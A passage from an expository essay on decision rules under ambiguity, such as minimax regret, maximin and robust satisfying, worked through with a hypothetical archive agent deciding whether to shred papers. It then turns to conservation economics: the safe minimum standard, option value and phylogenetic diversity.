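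In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret because of reversals like this one. He thought that an option the agent rejects should not affect its choice among the others. Manski replies that violating this condition is a fault only if it leads to worse results, and that a unique minimax regret choice is never dominated. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) uses such reversals to identify when someone perceives a situation as ambiguous.

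In the archive, though, the reversal does look like a fault. Accepting the offer has a higher expected value than shredding if the agent's credence in the content reading is above one third, and waiting does if it is below 0.95. Every credence meets at least one of these conditions, so once the offer exists, shredding never has the highest expected value. Although no single option dominates shredding, a lottery that accepts the offer with probability 19/29 and otherwise waits does. It averages 22.8 if content counts, compared with 10 for shredding, and −20 if originals count, the same as shredding.

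An agent allowed to choose at random would avoid shredding. Its best plan under minimax regret is to accept the offer with probability 0.42 and otherwise wait, which limits its average regret to 12.2 under either reading. But a random draw would then decide whether the originals were pulped, with a 42% chance that they were.

It can also help to trust a credence within a range. Manski describes rules that apply maximin or minimax regret to averages, using every credence that the agent considers reasonable. Suppose these run from 0.5 to 0.9:

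| | Lowest average payoff | Largest average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Scan, then shred now | −5 | 19.9 |
| Keep the papers for good | −1 | 27.9 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 4 | 18.9 |
| Accept the offer | 0 | 14.5 |

The agent should wait if its rule is to maximise its lowest average payoff, and accept the offer if its rule is to minimise its largest average regret. Neither rule leads it to shred the papers. Shredding would minimise the largest average regret only if the range stretched from below about 0.31 to above 0.95, so even rough knowledge can prevent the reversal.

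### Expired offers and new evidence

The offer will have expired by tomorrow. If the agent has not started the shredder by then, it must decide whether to keep comparing its options with the offer it turned down. If it does, it shreds the papers. If it considers only what it can still do, the regrets return to 19, 11 and 1, and it waits.

In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2016), Halpern and Leung study this question using the example of a student with an exam in two days. The payoffs below are chosen to fit their conditions.

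| | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Play both days | 2 | 8 | 8 |

She plays on the first day, intending to study on the second. By then, studying on both days is no longer possible. If she leaves that option out of the comparison, the largest regret is 4 for studying and 2 for playing, so she plays again. If she keeps it in, the largest regret is 6 for studying and 8 for playing, so she studies as planned.

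Halpern and Leung prove that an agent that keeps lost options in the comparison will never change its plans in this way if it learns nothing new. This helps the student, whose plan was reasonable. But the same rule would lead the archive agent to destroy the papers because of an offer it had refused and could no longer accept.

An agent that does learn something may abandon its plan even if it keeps lost options in the comparison. Suppose the archive agent runs the 80% test and gets the result "content". The test can be wrong, so both readings are still possible. If the agent now applies minimax regret afresh to choose among its remaining options, the largest regret is 20 for shredding and 10 for keeping the papers. It therefore keeps the papers, and it would have done the same after the opposite result, so the test had no effect on its choice.

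One solution, from Abraham Wald, whose work Manski builds on, is for the agent to choose a whole procedure in advance, including what it will do after each result, and stick to it. Halpern and Leung offer another, in which the agent gives each of its candidate probabilities a weight and multiplies regrets by these weights. Probabilities that predicted the evidence badly lose weight. The result "content" is four times as likely if content counts, so the weight on being certain of the originals reading falls to a quarter. The weighted regret of shredding is then 5, against 10 for keeping the papers, so the agent shreds as planned. The agent uses the weights much as it would use credences, but it doesn't have to treat them as exact probabilities.

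### Policies for unknown rewards

Researchers have used these rules for agents whose reward function nobody has fully specified. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) assumes that a user can give upper and lower bounds for each reward but not exact figures. The program proposes a policy, then looks for the reward function within the bounds that would make the policy's regret largest. It adds that reward function to a list, finds the policy whose maximum regret over the list is smallest, and repeats until no reward function within the bounds gives the policy more regret than those already listed.

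The program also uses regret to decide what to ask. In each question, it asks whether one reward lies above the middle of its range. It chooses rewards with wide ranges that affect either its current policy or the rival policy that could outperform it. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. By then, 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, because most of that uncertainty made no difference to the choice.

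They also tried a larger problem, sharing computing resources between two servers, which had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations. With maximin, the questions covered 68% of the combinations and the results were worse. However, the simulated users never made mistakes, and exact calculation was feasible only for small problems.

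An agent can have no regret and still not know its goal. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a limit on regret for one set of options generally doesn't carry over to another set, whereas a close estimate of the user's values does. For example, an agent that chose perfectly when the archive couldn't yet copy documents might not know what to do once it has a scanner.

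Zhang, Durfee and Singh apply minimax regret to side effects in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018). Their agent divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It changes nothing in the last group without the user's permission. The agent uses minimax regret only to choose which questions to ask, so a poor calculation can waste a question but can't make the agent do something the user hasn't allowed.

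In one example, a robot has to reach a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and the others involve opening a door and perhaps moving one of two boxes. The robot can ignore a third box and another door, since it wouldn't disturb them whatever the user said. If it may ask about only a few of the remaining features, it picks the set that minimizes how much better, in the worst case, asking about another set could have turned out.

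Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. It always found a query with the smallest possible worst-case regret. A simpler method, which adds questions greedily, often did as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets. The gap was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. In a later paper by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the agent knows of no safe plan and asks as few questions as possible to find one or prove that none exists.

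Minimax regret can also help during training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn the wrong goal because it almost always led to the right behaviour in training. For instance, a mouse is supposed to find cheese, but the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner of the maze, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of mazes and finding it earns a reward of at most 1, always going to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training for a high average reward may not correct such a small loss. Training for minimax regret uses an adversary that looks for mazes where the mouse does much worse than it could, so the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese somewhere else.

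The researchers proved that any policy close enough to the minimax regret optimum must also do well after the mazes change. They then compared training methods in three small worlds, varying the share of training mazes in which the two goals called for different behaviour. In the corner world, ordinary training needed a share of about 10%, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. Training with the strongest adversary, which could alter mazes and was given the best possible score in each, worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share they tried, down to one maze in 100,000. When the same adversary had to estimate the best score, training with it did worse than ordinary training in a world where the mouse collected keys to open chests.

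This training requires a reliable reward in the rare mazes where the goals conflict, so it helps when designers know what they want but rarely include cases that show it. The method can't determine the correct scores, but if the archive's designers could supply them for cases in which a scan survived and the original did not, it could teach an agent to treat scans and originals differently.

Other recent work prepares for several possible reward functions at once. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) considers a finite list of environments with the same states and actions but possibly different rewards, and measures a policy by its worst regret across the list. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a policy against the worst utility function within a set distance of an estimate. They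 prove that their training methods converge and also observe convergence in experiments, including one on language model safety. The designer still has to choose which environments to list in the first approach and what distance to allow in the second.

### Lists, scales and floors

None of these rules requires a credence in each reading, but all of them depend on other choices. Dividing the content reading into ten versions with the same payoffs doesn't change the largest regret, although it did change the penalty based on auxiliary goals. Adding one strange reading, however, can change which action the agent should take. Suppose the designers might have wanted the papers destroyed at once, so that shredding now is worth 0 and keeping them for another period is worth −40. Waiting then has a largest regret of 40, and under minimax regret the agent should shred the papers even if it finds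 this reading absurd. To leave the reading out, the agent has to judge it too unlikely to matter, and that judgment is a crude credence.

Maximin can fail to distinguish between options when the list of candidate reward functions is long enough. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes an agent choosing between two responses, scoring each by the lowest reward that any candidate function gives it. Both score 0, so the agent cannot identify the good one.

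Maximin can also let a single reading with very low payoffs determine the choice. If shredding were worth −100 under some third reading and waiting −101, the agent would shred the papers to gain 1, however much it stood to lose under the other two. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that when the payoffs in one state are always lower than those in every other state, the usual axioms behind maximin permit ignoring that state.

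Minimax regret also depends on the scale of the payoffs under each reading. If the stakes under the originals reading were one twentieth as large, the largest regret would be 0.95 for shredding and 1 for waiting, so the agent would shred. Expected value has the same weakness. Maximin is also affected by adding a constant to every payoff under one reading. Adding 30 under the originals reading makes the lowest payoff 10 for shredding and 9 for waiting, which reverses the choice. This doesn't affect minimax regret, because it uses only the differences between payoffs within a reading.

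A designer could rescale each reading so that its best payoff is 1 and its worst is 0. The offer would still cause the reversal, because the largest regret would be 0.66 for shredding and 0.68 for waiting.

Robust satisficing ignores the offer unless the agent would accept it, but it depends on the floor:

| Floor | Credence in content needed to wait | Credence in content needed to shred |
|---|---|---|
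| −1 | any | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 8.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.97 |

If the floor is above 8.5, shredding meets it over a wider range of credences than waiting does. An agent that insists on a very good result therefore takes the larger risk. Ben-Haim's approach doesn't determine the floor, so the archive's designers would have to set it without knowing which reading is correct.

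### Two assessments of robust satisficing

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing implicitly relies on probabilities. Waiting meets the floor of 0 over 90% of the range of credences, and shredding meets it over a third. Comparing these percentages treats equal parts of the range as equally important, much like assigning each credence the same probability. But an agent that assigned those probabilities would have an average credence of 0.5 and could use that to choose.

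They suggest replying that if the evidence is too vague to support any exact credence, no single credence in the range is correct, and a share of the range isn't a probability of anything. They are not sure that this will persuade everyone. The reply also fails when the agent counts possible states of the world instead of credences, because exactly one of those states is true. The archive agent can avoid the problem when it compares waiting with shredding, since waiting passes at every credence where shredding does. It needs a way to measure the range only when each option passes at some credence where the other fails.

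They also ask why an agent should look for an option that is good enough over the widest range instead of one that is best over the widest range. They answer by comparing credences to voters. Waiting is the best option over 58% of the range, and the offer is best over the other 42%. If there were two ways of waiting, each best over half of that 58%, the offer would win with 42% of the votes to 29% for each of them, although waiting would be no less attractive than before. If each credence instead approves every option that meets the floor, the two ways of waiting don't take votes from each other.

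This works only if the floor is fixed, but analysts who use robust satisficing often define "good enough" as having low regret, so a new option can change which of the others qualify. In one climate study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, Robalino and Lempert scored taxes, subsidies and a mix of both by their regret across 1,611 sets of assumptions. Lempert and his colleagues defend this measure because people want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad would rather use a fixed floor, especially for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect would be catastrophic even if nobody could have prevented it and there was therefore no choice to regret. They don't claim that robust satisficing is the best rule, since other ways of counting votes might do better, and they set aside uncertainty about values.

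The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich is much more critical of info-gap theory. He reviews a chapter by Ben-Haim in *Review 2-2022* (2022), on a website that refers to "voodoo decision making". He mainly objects that the theory measures robustness outward from an estimate, although it is meant for cases where the estimate may be badly wrong. Suppose the archive could sign a contract to exhibit the originals, worth 4 if originals count and −1 if content does. The contract meets a floor of 0 whenever the credence in content is at most 0.8, which is 80% of the range. The offer to pulp the papers meets that floor only when the credence is at least 0.5, which is 50% of the range. But if the estimate is 0.7, the offer tolerates an error of 0.2 and the contract only 0.1, so info-gap theory favours pulping.

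A defender of the theory can reasonably reply that credences near the estimate of 0.7 deserve more attention if that estimate came from reliable evidence, but then the agent has less need for the theory. Liu and colleagues' method has a similar limit, because it protects only against utility functions close to the estimated one.

Sniedovich also argues that info-gap theory is a form of maximin, which he describes in *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* as almost synonymous with robust decision-making. He is right about the mathematics, since an agent using the theory looks for the largest error at which even the worst result is good enough. But the theory can still be useful. In ordinary maximin, the agent fixes how much can go wrong and works out how bad the result could be. With info-gap theory, it may find it easier to start from an acceptable result and work out how much can go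 wrong.

### When the rules favour reversible acts

Minimax regret favours waiting if the agent will learn which reading is correct and can still take the best act for that reading afterwards. The regret from waiting is then only the loss caused by the delay. With the payoffs for shredding unchanged, the archive agent should wait if this loss is below 10. When it trusted its credence of 0.7 and maximised expected value, the limit was 6.

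Minimax regret can favour an irreversible act if the agent will never learn the answer. Keeping the papers has a regret of 11 and shredding them has a regret of 19, so the agent keeps them. But if shredding gained 20 instead of 10, keeping them would have a regret of 21, and the agent would shred them.

Waiting is also less attractive if the building's owner might clear the basement, as in the earlier example, and the agent has no idea how likely this is. If content counts and the owner clears the basement before anyone has scanned the papers, waiting is worth −11, a regret of 21. The largest regret from shredding is still 19, so the agent should shred unless it can scan the papers before it waits. Scanning first reduces the largest regret from waiting to 11.

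Maximin favours the option with the best worst case. This protects the papers from an agent that might shred them, but it would favour drastic action if leaving things alone could turn out even worse. Robust satisficing favours waiting when the minimum acceptable payoff is low enough for waiting to meet it. If the agent requires an average payoff of 12, waiting and shredding both fall short at every credence, and only the offer to pulp the papers can meet that requirement.

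## Preserving species whose future value is unknown

Conservationists face a version of the archive agent's problem, because extinction is irreversible and later generations may value a species for reasons nobody now foresees. Economists have argued since the 1950s about how much to give up to preserve that possibility, and biologists have since tested one method of choosing what to keep.

The horseshoe crab shows how far a species' value can change. Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, notes that some American states once paid bounties for killing it as a pest, but medical researchers later used it to detect bacterial toxins. He separates two kinds of uncertainty. Social uncertainty is about what people will want. The bison was the basis of the Plains Indians' economy, while Americans today value it for its beauty and history and as a source of genes for cattle breeding.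 Natural uncertainty is about what a species contains. When Bishop wrote, scientists had screened only about 2% of flowering plants for alkaloids, the group of compounds that includes morphine and quinine.

An agent that knows exactly what its papers are, but not whether "record" covers them, has something like social uncertainty. If it also has boxes that nobody has opened, it has natural uncertainty about their contents. This difference matters for the decision rules in the previous section.

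### The safe minimum standard

The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the safe minimum standard in his book *Resource Conservation* (1952). Society meets the standard by keeping renewable resources out of a "critical zone", where use has depleted them so far that reversing the decline is no longer economical. A species enters this zone when it has too few members or too little habitat left.

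*Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard* (Seidl and Tisdell, 2000) points out that the critical zone is an economic threshold, which depends on technology, people's wants and social institutions. A population may become too expensive to restore well before its recovery is biologically impossible. Nobody knows exactly where the zone begins, so Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted a margin of safety. He also preferred to define the standard by practices and conditions, such as a healthy level of oxygen in a river, because a single number could seldom describe the zone. An archive could likewise set rules for humidity and handling instead of guessing how many damaged files would be too many.

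Ciriacy-Wantrup compared the safe minimum standard to insurance, where people accept a small certain cost to avoid a large possible loss. He expected the cost to be small in most cases if people acted early, because preventing extinction requires keeping only a remnant population alive.

Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, gave the safe minimum standard its best-known form, which is to avoid extinction unless the social costs are unacceptably large. His 1977 paper explains the exception. Ciriacy-Wantrup had linked the standard to minimising the largest possible loss. If the worst conceivable loss from an extinction were $300 million, following this approach strictly would require society to pay $299,999,999 to prevent it. This approach also requires a complete list of outcomes and payoffs, which nobody has for a species.

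Economists disagree about how much Bishop changed the safe minimum standard. Seidl and Tisdell quote Ciriacy-Wantrup as wanting the standard met "under all conditions", and they think Bishop's exception encouraged others to treat the standard as an addition to cost–benefit analysis. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, reply in effect that Ciriacy-Wantrup called it a policy objective, and that other objectives could presumably take precedence.

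Bishop's main example was the California condor, a vulture with about 50 birds left. Oil companies were interested in its last major nesting area, and drilling there would almost certainly have wiped out the condor. He estimated the benefits of development at $3 million a year, probably an overestimate, and noted that this was perhaps 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum. He did not estimate the condor's future value. Under the standard, society only has to decide whether the cost of keeping the bird is too high, which shifts the burden of argument from conservationists to developers.

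Whether the cost of conservation is too high also depends on who pays. Seidl and Tisdell describe Ulrich Hampicke's argument that in many poor countries a fairer distribution of wealth would make the cost bearable, so meeting the claims of future generations would require redistribution rather than sacrifice.

Critics say the safe minimum standard is inconsistent because it accepts comparing costs and benefits for ordinary decisions but drops the method when a species is at risk. Farmer and Randall (1998), in *The Rationality of a Safe Minimum Standard*, answer that the account of social welfare behind ordinary decisions may be incomplete, and that many moral positions support a switch to safety. This reply fits an agent with an ambiguous goal fairly well, because the agent's payoffs are reliable for acts that every reading of the goal treats alike but least reliable where the readings disagree.

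### Two games about a cure

Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop both used game theory to support the safe minimum standard, treating the decision whether to preserve a species as a game between society and nature. Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, found that this argument depends on what is uncertain. They described two equally plausible games in which minimising the largest possible loss leads to opposite choices, preservation in one and extinction in the other.

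The payoffs below are illustrative. Developing a species' habitat is worth 3 but destroys the species. A disease reduces society's payoff by 20 unless there is a cure, and only this species could supply one.

In the insurance game, people know that the species holds the cure but not whether the disease will come:

| | No disease | Disease | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
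| Develop | 3 | −17 | −17 | 17 |

In the lottery game, the disease is certain to come, but people do not know whether the species holds the cure:

| | Species holds no cure | Species holds the cure | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | −20 | 0 | −20 | 3 |
| Develop | −17 | −17 | −17 | 17 |

In the insurance game, the worst result is to develop the land and then need the cure, so the minimax-loss rule favours preservation. In the lottery game, the worst result is to preserve the species and find no cure in it, because society then has the disease and has also given up the income from the land. The same rule therefore favours extinction. Ready and Bishop concluded that game theory could not justify the safe minimum standard.

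Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations of the safe minimum standard*, argued that minimising the largest loss, which amounts to maximin, was the wrong rule to use. Minimax regret favours preservation in both games. He also objected that minimising the largest loss violates John Milnor's axiom that adding a constant to every payoff in one state should not change the choice. Subtracting 20 from both payoffs in the "no disease" column turns the insurance game into the lottery game and reverses the rule's choice.

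Someone who trusts their probabilities would also treat the two games alike. In both, preserving the species has the higher expected value if the chance that it will be needed, or that it holds the cure, is above 15%.

Minimax regret favours preserving the species only when developing the land is worth less than half of what the disease would cost. If the land is worth $B$ and the disease costs $L$, the largest regret is $B$ for preserving and $L - B$ for developing, and $B$ is the smaller of the two only when it is less than $L/2$. With a disease costing 20, the rule favours development in both games once the land is worth more than 10. Palmini accepts that the standard depends on the benefits given up.

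Real cases usually combine both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose there is a 30% chance of the disease and, independently, a 30% chance that the species holds the cure. Preserving the species then has only a 9% chance of providing a needed cure, so development has the higher expected value. Minimax regret still favours preservation, because the largest possible regret is still 3 for preserving and 17 for developing. How much this counts in the rule's favour depends on whether there is good reason to believe the two 30% estimates.

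In *Species preservation versus development*, Grijalva, Berrens and Shaw (2011) asked 117 university students in the United States and Mexico to choose between preserving a species that might provide a cure for a disease and developing its habitat. Support for preservation varied with the type of game, the size of the disease's cost relative to the benefits of development, and the students' risk aversion. The students' preferences also differed in ways that these measures did not explain. The experiment is evidence of how people respond to the two games but cannot show which response is wise.

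Both games leave out possibilities that nobody has thought of. Bishop and Scott use the term nescience for knowing that we don't know all the possible states of the world. Penicillin, which comes from a mould, and the cancer drug taxol, which comes from the Pacific yew, were once such surprises. Bishop and Scott consider Charles Perrings's proposal to plan for the "focus loss", the largest loss that decision-makers would find believable. This keeps the most far-fetched disaster from determining the decision, and an agent could use the same method to set aside an absurd reading of its goal. But Bishop and Scott object that what seems believable changes as people learn, so the method puts too little weight on avoiding irreversible acts. They suggest using the safe minimum standard as a rule of thumb instead, and ordinary economics for everything that doesn't threaten a species.

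### The standard in law

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 has a similar structure. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* that the Act barred completing a nearly finished dam because it would destroy the only known habitat of the snail darter, a small fish. Congress then created a committee that can exempt projects from the Act. The committee refused to exempt the dam, but Congress exempted it by a separate law in 1979.

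In *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach*, Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues (1998) used models of the whole regional economy to examine whether protecting endangered fishes in the Colorado and Virgin river systems would have excessive economic consequences. They concluded that the legal framework of the Endangered Species Act is consistent with the safe minimum standard, under which protection is the default but high costs can override it. This finding is about the law's structure, so it doesn't establish whether the law makes exceptions in the right cases.

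The snail darter also shows that conservation has its own problem with ontology. In 2025, biologists including Thomas Near of Yale University reported that the fish is a population of the stargazing darter, not a separate species. If they are right, the dam never threatened a species with extinction, though it did threaten a population that somebody might have valued. The Act's protection depended on how biologists distinguished species, much as the archive's duty depends on whether its model separates originals from copies.

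### Choosing what to save

A rule that considers one species at a time gives little information about the total cost. If each of the 188 American animals that Bishop counted as officially threatened had cost as much to preserve as the condor, the total would have been $564 million a year. Bishop thought the condor was unusually expensive because its habitat might contain oil. Even so, people with a limited budget have to choose among species.

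Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, derived a formula for ranking conservation projects. The priority of species $i$ is

$$R_i = (D_i + U_i)\,\frac{\Delta P_i}{C_i},$$

where $D_i$ is its distinctiveness from other species, $U_i$ its direct value to people, $\Delta P_i$ the amount by which the project would raise its chance of survival, and $C_i$ the project's cost.

Suppose a rare lizard has a distinctiveness of 50 and a direct value of 5, and spending $1 million would raise its chance of survival by 5 percentage points. Its score is (50 + 5) × 0.05 = 2.75. A finch has a distinctiveness of 5 and a direct value of 10, but the same money would raise its chance of survival by 40 percentage points, so it ranks higher, with a score of (5 + 10) × 0.40 = 6. Adding distinctiveness to direct value requires measuring both on one scale, which raises the same difficulty as comparing payoffs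 across interpretations.

Related species also share features, so guaranteeing the survival of one can be better than giving several a poor chance. Suppose two species share ten features and each has two of its own. A budget could either guarantee the survival of one species, which would save 12 features, or give each an independent 50% chance. The second option would save an average of 0.75 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 9.5 features, because the shared features survive unless both species die out. The magazine column *Free exchange* presents an extreme version of this reasoning, in which the best ark carries a single species. That conclusion depends on the costs. If the same budget could give each species an 80% chance, dividing it would save 12.8 features on average, more than the 12 from a guarantee.

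Nobody can count the undiscovered features of species, so in 1992 the biologist Daniel Faith proposed phylogenetic diversity as a stand-in. It is the total length of the branches that connect a set of species on the tree of life, often measured in millions of years. New features arise along the branches and pass to descendants, so a set with more total branch length should have more features, including ones nobody has noticed. The argument depends on features arising fairly steadily and on lineages seldom losing them or evolving the same ones independently.

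Suppose that, of four species, A and B separated 5 million years ago, their lineage separated from that of C 30 million years ago, and D separated from the other three 50 million years ago. The total branch length, measured back to the common ancestor of all four, is 135 million years.

| Species kept | Branch length kept (million years) |
|---|---|
| A and B | 55 |
| A and C | 80 |
| A and D | 100 |
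| All four | 135 |

Someone who can keep only two species should therefore not choose both A and B. Losing A alone removes only 5 million years of evolutionary history, because B preserves the part they share. Losing both removes 35 million, far more than the sum of the two separate losses. A planner who assesses each extinction separately can miss this, as can an archive that discards "spare" copies one at a time.

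### Does branch length predict usefulness?

In *Prioritizing phylogenetic diversity captures functional diversity unreliably* (2018), Florent Mazel and colleagues tested whether choosing species for phylogenetic diversity also captures functional diversity, the range of ecologically important traits that can already be measured. Using data on more than 15,000 vertebrate species, they compared sets chosen to maximize phylogenetic diversity with random sets of the same size. The chosen sets had 18% more functional diversity on average, but in over a third of the comparisons they had less than the random sets. Mazel and colleagues therefore called the method a risky strategy.

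Nisha Owen and colleagues replied in *Global conservation of phylogenetic diversity captures more than just functional diversity* (2019) that the purpose of phylogenetic diversity is to preserve features in general, including those nobody has measured, so its success with a few known traits is only part of its value. This is a fair account of the purpose, but it makes the claim harder to test. A method that protects unknown features should at least do well at protecting known features when its users select species without data on those features.

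Later studies tried something similar by looking at how people use plants. In *Maximum levels of global phylogenetic diversity efficiently capture plant services for humankind* (2021), Rafael Molina-Venegas and colleagues drew on a worldwide review of recorded plant uses. They found that sets of plants with the greatest phylogenetic diversity captured significantly more of those uses than random sets did.

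Rikki Gumbs, who co-wrote the 2019 reply, led a similar test on birds, reported in *Conserving avian evolutionary history can effectively safeguard future benefits for people* (2023). The researchers selected birds for branch length without considering how people use them, then counted how many of the selected species people use. They treated this as equivalent to choosing the birds before people had discovered the uses. Selecting for phylogenetic diversity did better than random selection in 60% of the tests. Its success depended on how common each use was and how widely the use was spread across the evolutionary tree.

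The spread of useful species across the evolutionary tree matters because choosing by branch length favours isolated species. Suppose there are 90 closely related songbird species that people keep as pets and 10 isolated species that they don't. A planner who chooses ten species by branch length might take nine isolated species and one songbird, while a random choice would include nine songbirds on average. Random choice is better if the aim is to keep as many useful species as possible, but if one songbird is enough to keep the use available, both methods succeed. Archivists face the same choice between saving many examples of one kind of document and at least one of each kind.

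Gumbs and colleagues also ranked threatened birds by how unusual their measured traits were. This did about as well as ranking them by evolutionary history, but the two methods produced largely different sets of species. The researchers therefore recommend protecting both kinds of diversity.

The evidence supports phylogenetic diversity as a modest improvement on choosing species at random. It is weaker for unforeseen uses. People tend to look for new drugs and foods among the relatives of plants they already use, so recorded uses may cluster among related species partly because people looked there. A future technology could also make very different features valuable.

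### Can option value justify saving anything?

The possibility that an obscure species will prove as valuable as the mould that produced penicillin is not enough reason to preserve it. Any obscure organism might prove that valuable, and the same argument would protect every scrap of paper in an archive, so it doesn't help someone who has to choose what to keep. Development may also have unforeseen benefits, such as income that pays for medical research. The case for preservation needs a further reason, for example that a remnant would cost little to keep or that development can wait.

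Some people avoid the comparison by treating nature as infinitely valuable, an approach that Colyvan, Justus and Regan (2010) reject in *The natural environment is valuable but not infinitely valuable*. Infinite value would be useless for setting priorities, since a 1% chance of saving something infinitely valuable has the same infinite expected value as a 99% chance. Bishop and Scott instead recommend a "soft constraint", under which economists first assume that society will preserve the species and work out the cheapest way to do so, and the public then decides whether to pay.

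A preserved species can still do harm. Wolves kill livestock, and mosquitoes spread malaria. A count of branch length gives equal weight to a new poison and a new medicine. Sometimes people can keep the option while containing the harm. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold the virus for research. Containment is risky because an escape could also be irreversible.

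Estimates of what species are worth to drug companies are often small. David Simpson, Roger Sedjo and John Reid estimated in 1996 that even in areas exceptionally rich in species, the search for new drugs made an extra hectare of land worth less than $21. A simplified calculation shows why. Let $n$ species each have an independent probability $p$ of containing a drug worth $R$, and suppose that a second discovery adds nothing. One more species matters only if it has the drug and none of the others does, so it is worth

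$$R\,p\,(1-p)^n.$$

The value of an extra species depends on $p$, the probability that any given species contains the drug. With a drug worth $1 billion and 100,000 other species, the extra species is worth about $100 if $p$ is one in ten million, because it almost certainly won't contain the drug. If $p$ is one in a thousand, it is worth practically nothing, because some other species will almost certainly have the drug. The value peaks at about $3,700, when $p$ is close to one in 100,000.

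Bishop and Scott discuss a higher estimate by Simpson and Amy Craft, who valued one more species for drug research at about $33,000. Simpson and Craft also estimated that losing a quarter of all species would cost $111 billion, or about 0.01% of the world's projected output. Bishop and Scott point out that these figures leave out crops, fuels and the support that ecosystems give to human life. The model also assumes that drugs are close substitutes for one another, yet researchers kept looking for AIDS treatments even though aspirin relieved some of the symptoms. When Craft and Simpson later tried a model without this assumption, they found that the value of a species depended on the model.

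The discount rate also matters. At the 3% that Simpson and Craft used, a dollar's worth of medicine a hundred years from now counts for about five cents, even though the safe minimum standard is meant to protect the people who would need it.

These estimates are a good reason not to justify preserving each species by the drug it might yield. Diversity as a whole could still be valuable, because a resource can be essential even when one more unit of it is worth very little. *Species Preservation and Biodiversity Value*, which treats species as financial options, likewise finds that an extra species is worth less when there are already many. It also finds that a species is worth more if its value tends to rise when the value of the species in use falls. People therefore gain most from keeping something that would be useful if their present resources failed.

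### From species to interpretations

This suggests that an agent choosing which interpretations to protect should keep ones that differ from each other. Attainable utility preservation had trouble with ten versions of the content reading, and arranging the readings in a tree would reduce that trouble. Suppose the ten content readings share a branch of length 9 and each has its own twig of length 1, while the originals reading has a separate branch of length 10. Protecting two content readings preserves a total length of 11, while protecting one content reading and the originals reading preserves 20. Adding a hundred more content readings would not change these totals.

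But interpretations have no common record of descent from which an agent could draw that tree. Biologists can estimate branch lengths from DNA, which gives them a measure of similarity that does not depend on what people value. Whoever sets the lengths for interpretations has to judge which differences between them are important. There is also no large collection of past cases, like the records of plant uses, on which to test the result. Branch length also does not reflect credence, so a bizarre interpretation on a long branch of its own would receive a great deal of protection.

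Species differ from interpretations in how their values combine. If five preserved plants turn out to contain useful drugs, people can use all five. If the archive preserves what five conflicting readings require and only one reading is correct, the effort spent on the other four served only to guard against choosing the wrong one. Interpretations also conflict more sharply than species do. Saving one species rarely requires destroying another, but one reading of a goal may forbid what another requires.

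A species can also become valuable later, simply because future people want something from it that nobody wants today. For an agent trying to carry out what its designers originally meant, new wants matter only as evidence of that meaning. The comparison with species is closer if the designers left the meaning for later people to settle, because the agent then has the same reason as a conservationist to preserve options for them.

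Bishop and Scott's strongest argument for caution may be their comparison with trustees. Under US trust law, a trustee must take more care with other people's property than a prudent person would take with their own, and put protecting it ahead of making it grow. Bishop and Scott think the present generation holds the earth's resources in a similar trust. An agent working for somebody else is also a kind of trustee, so it has a reason to give losses more weight than gains. But a trustee has a document that identifies the property and its purpose, while the archive agent has an instruction to preserve "records", and it is unclear what that word covers.

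That doubt also affects the exception for unacceptably large costs. Bishop left it to society to decide when a species costs too much to save, and Congress gave the decision to a committee. An agent that decided this itself would have to use the values it is unsure about. The agent can still find the cheapest way to keep the originals, as economists do under a soft constraint, and let the people it works for decide whether that costs too much.
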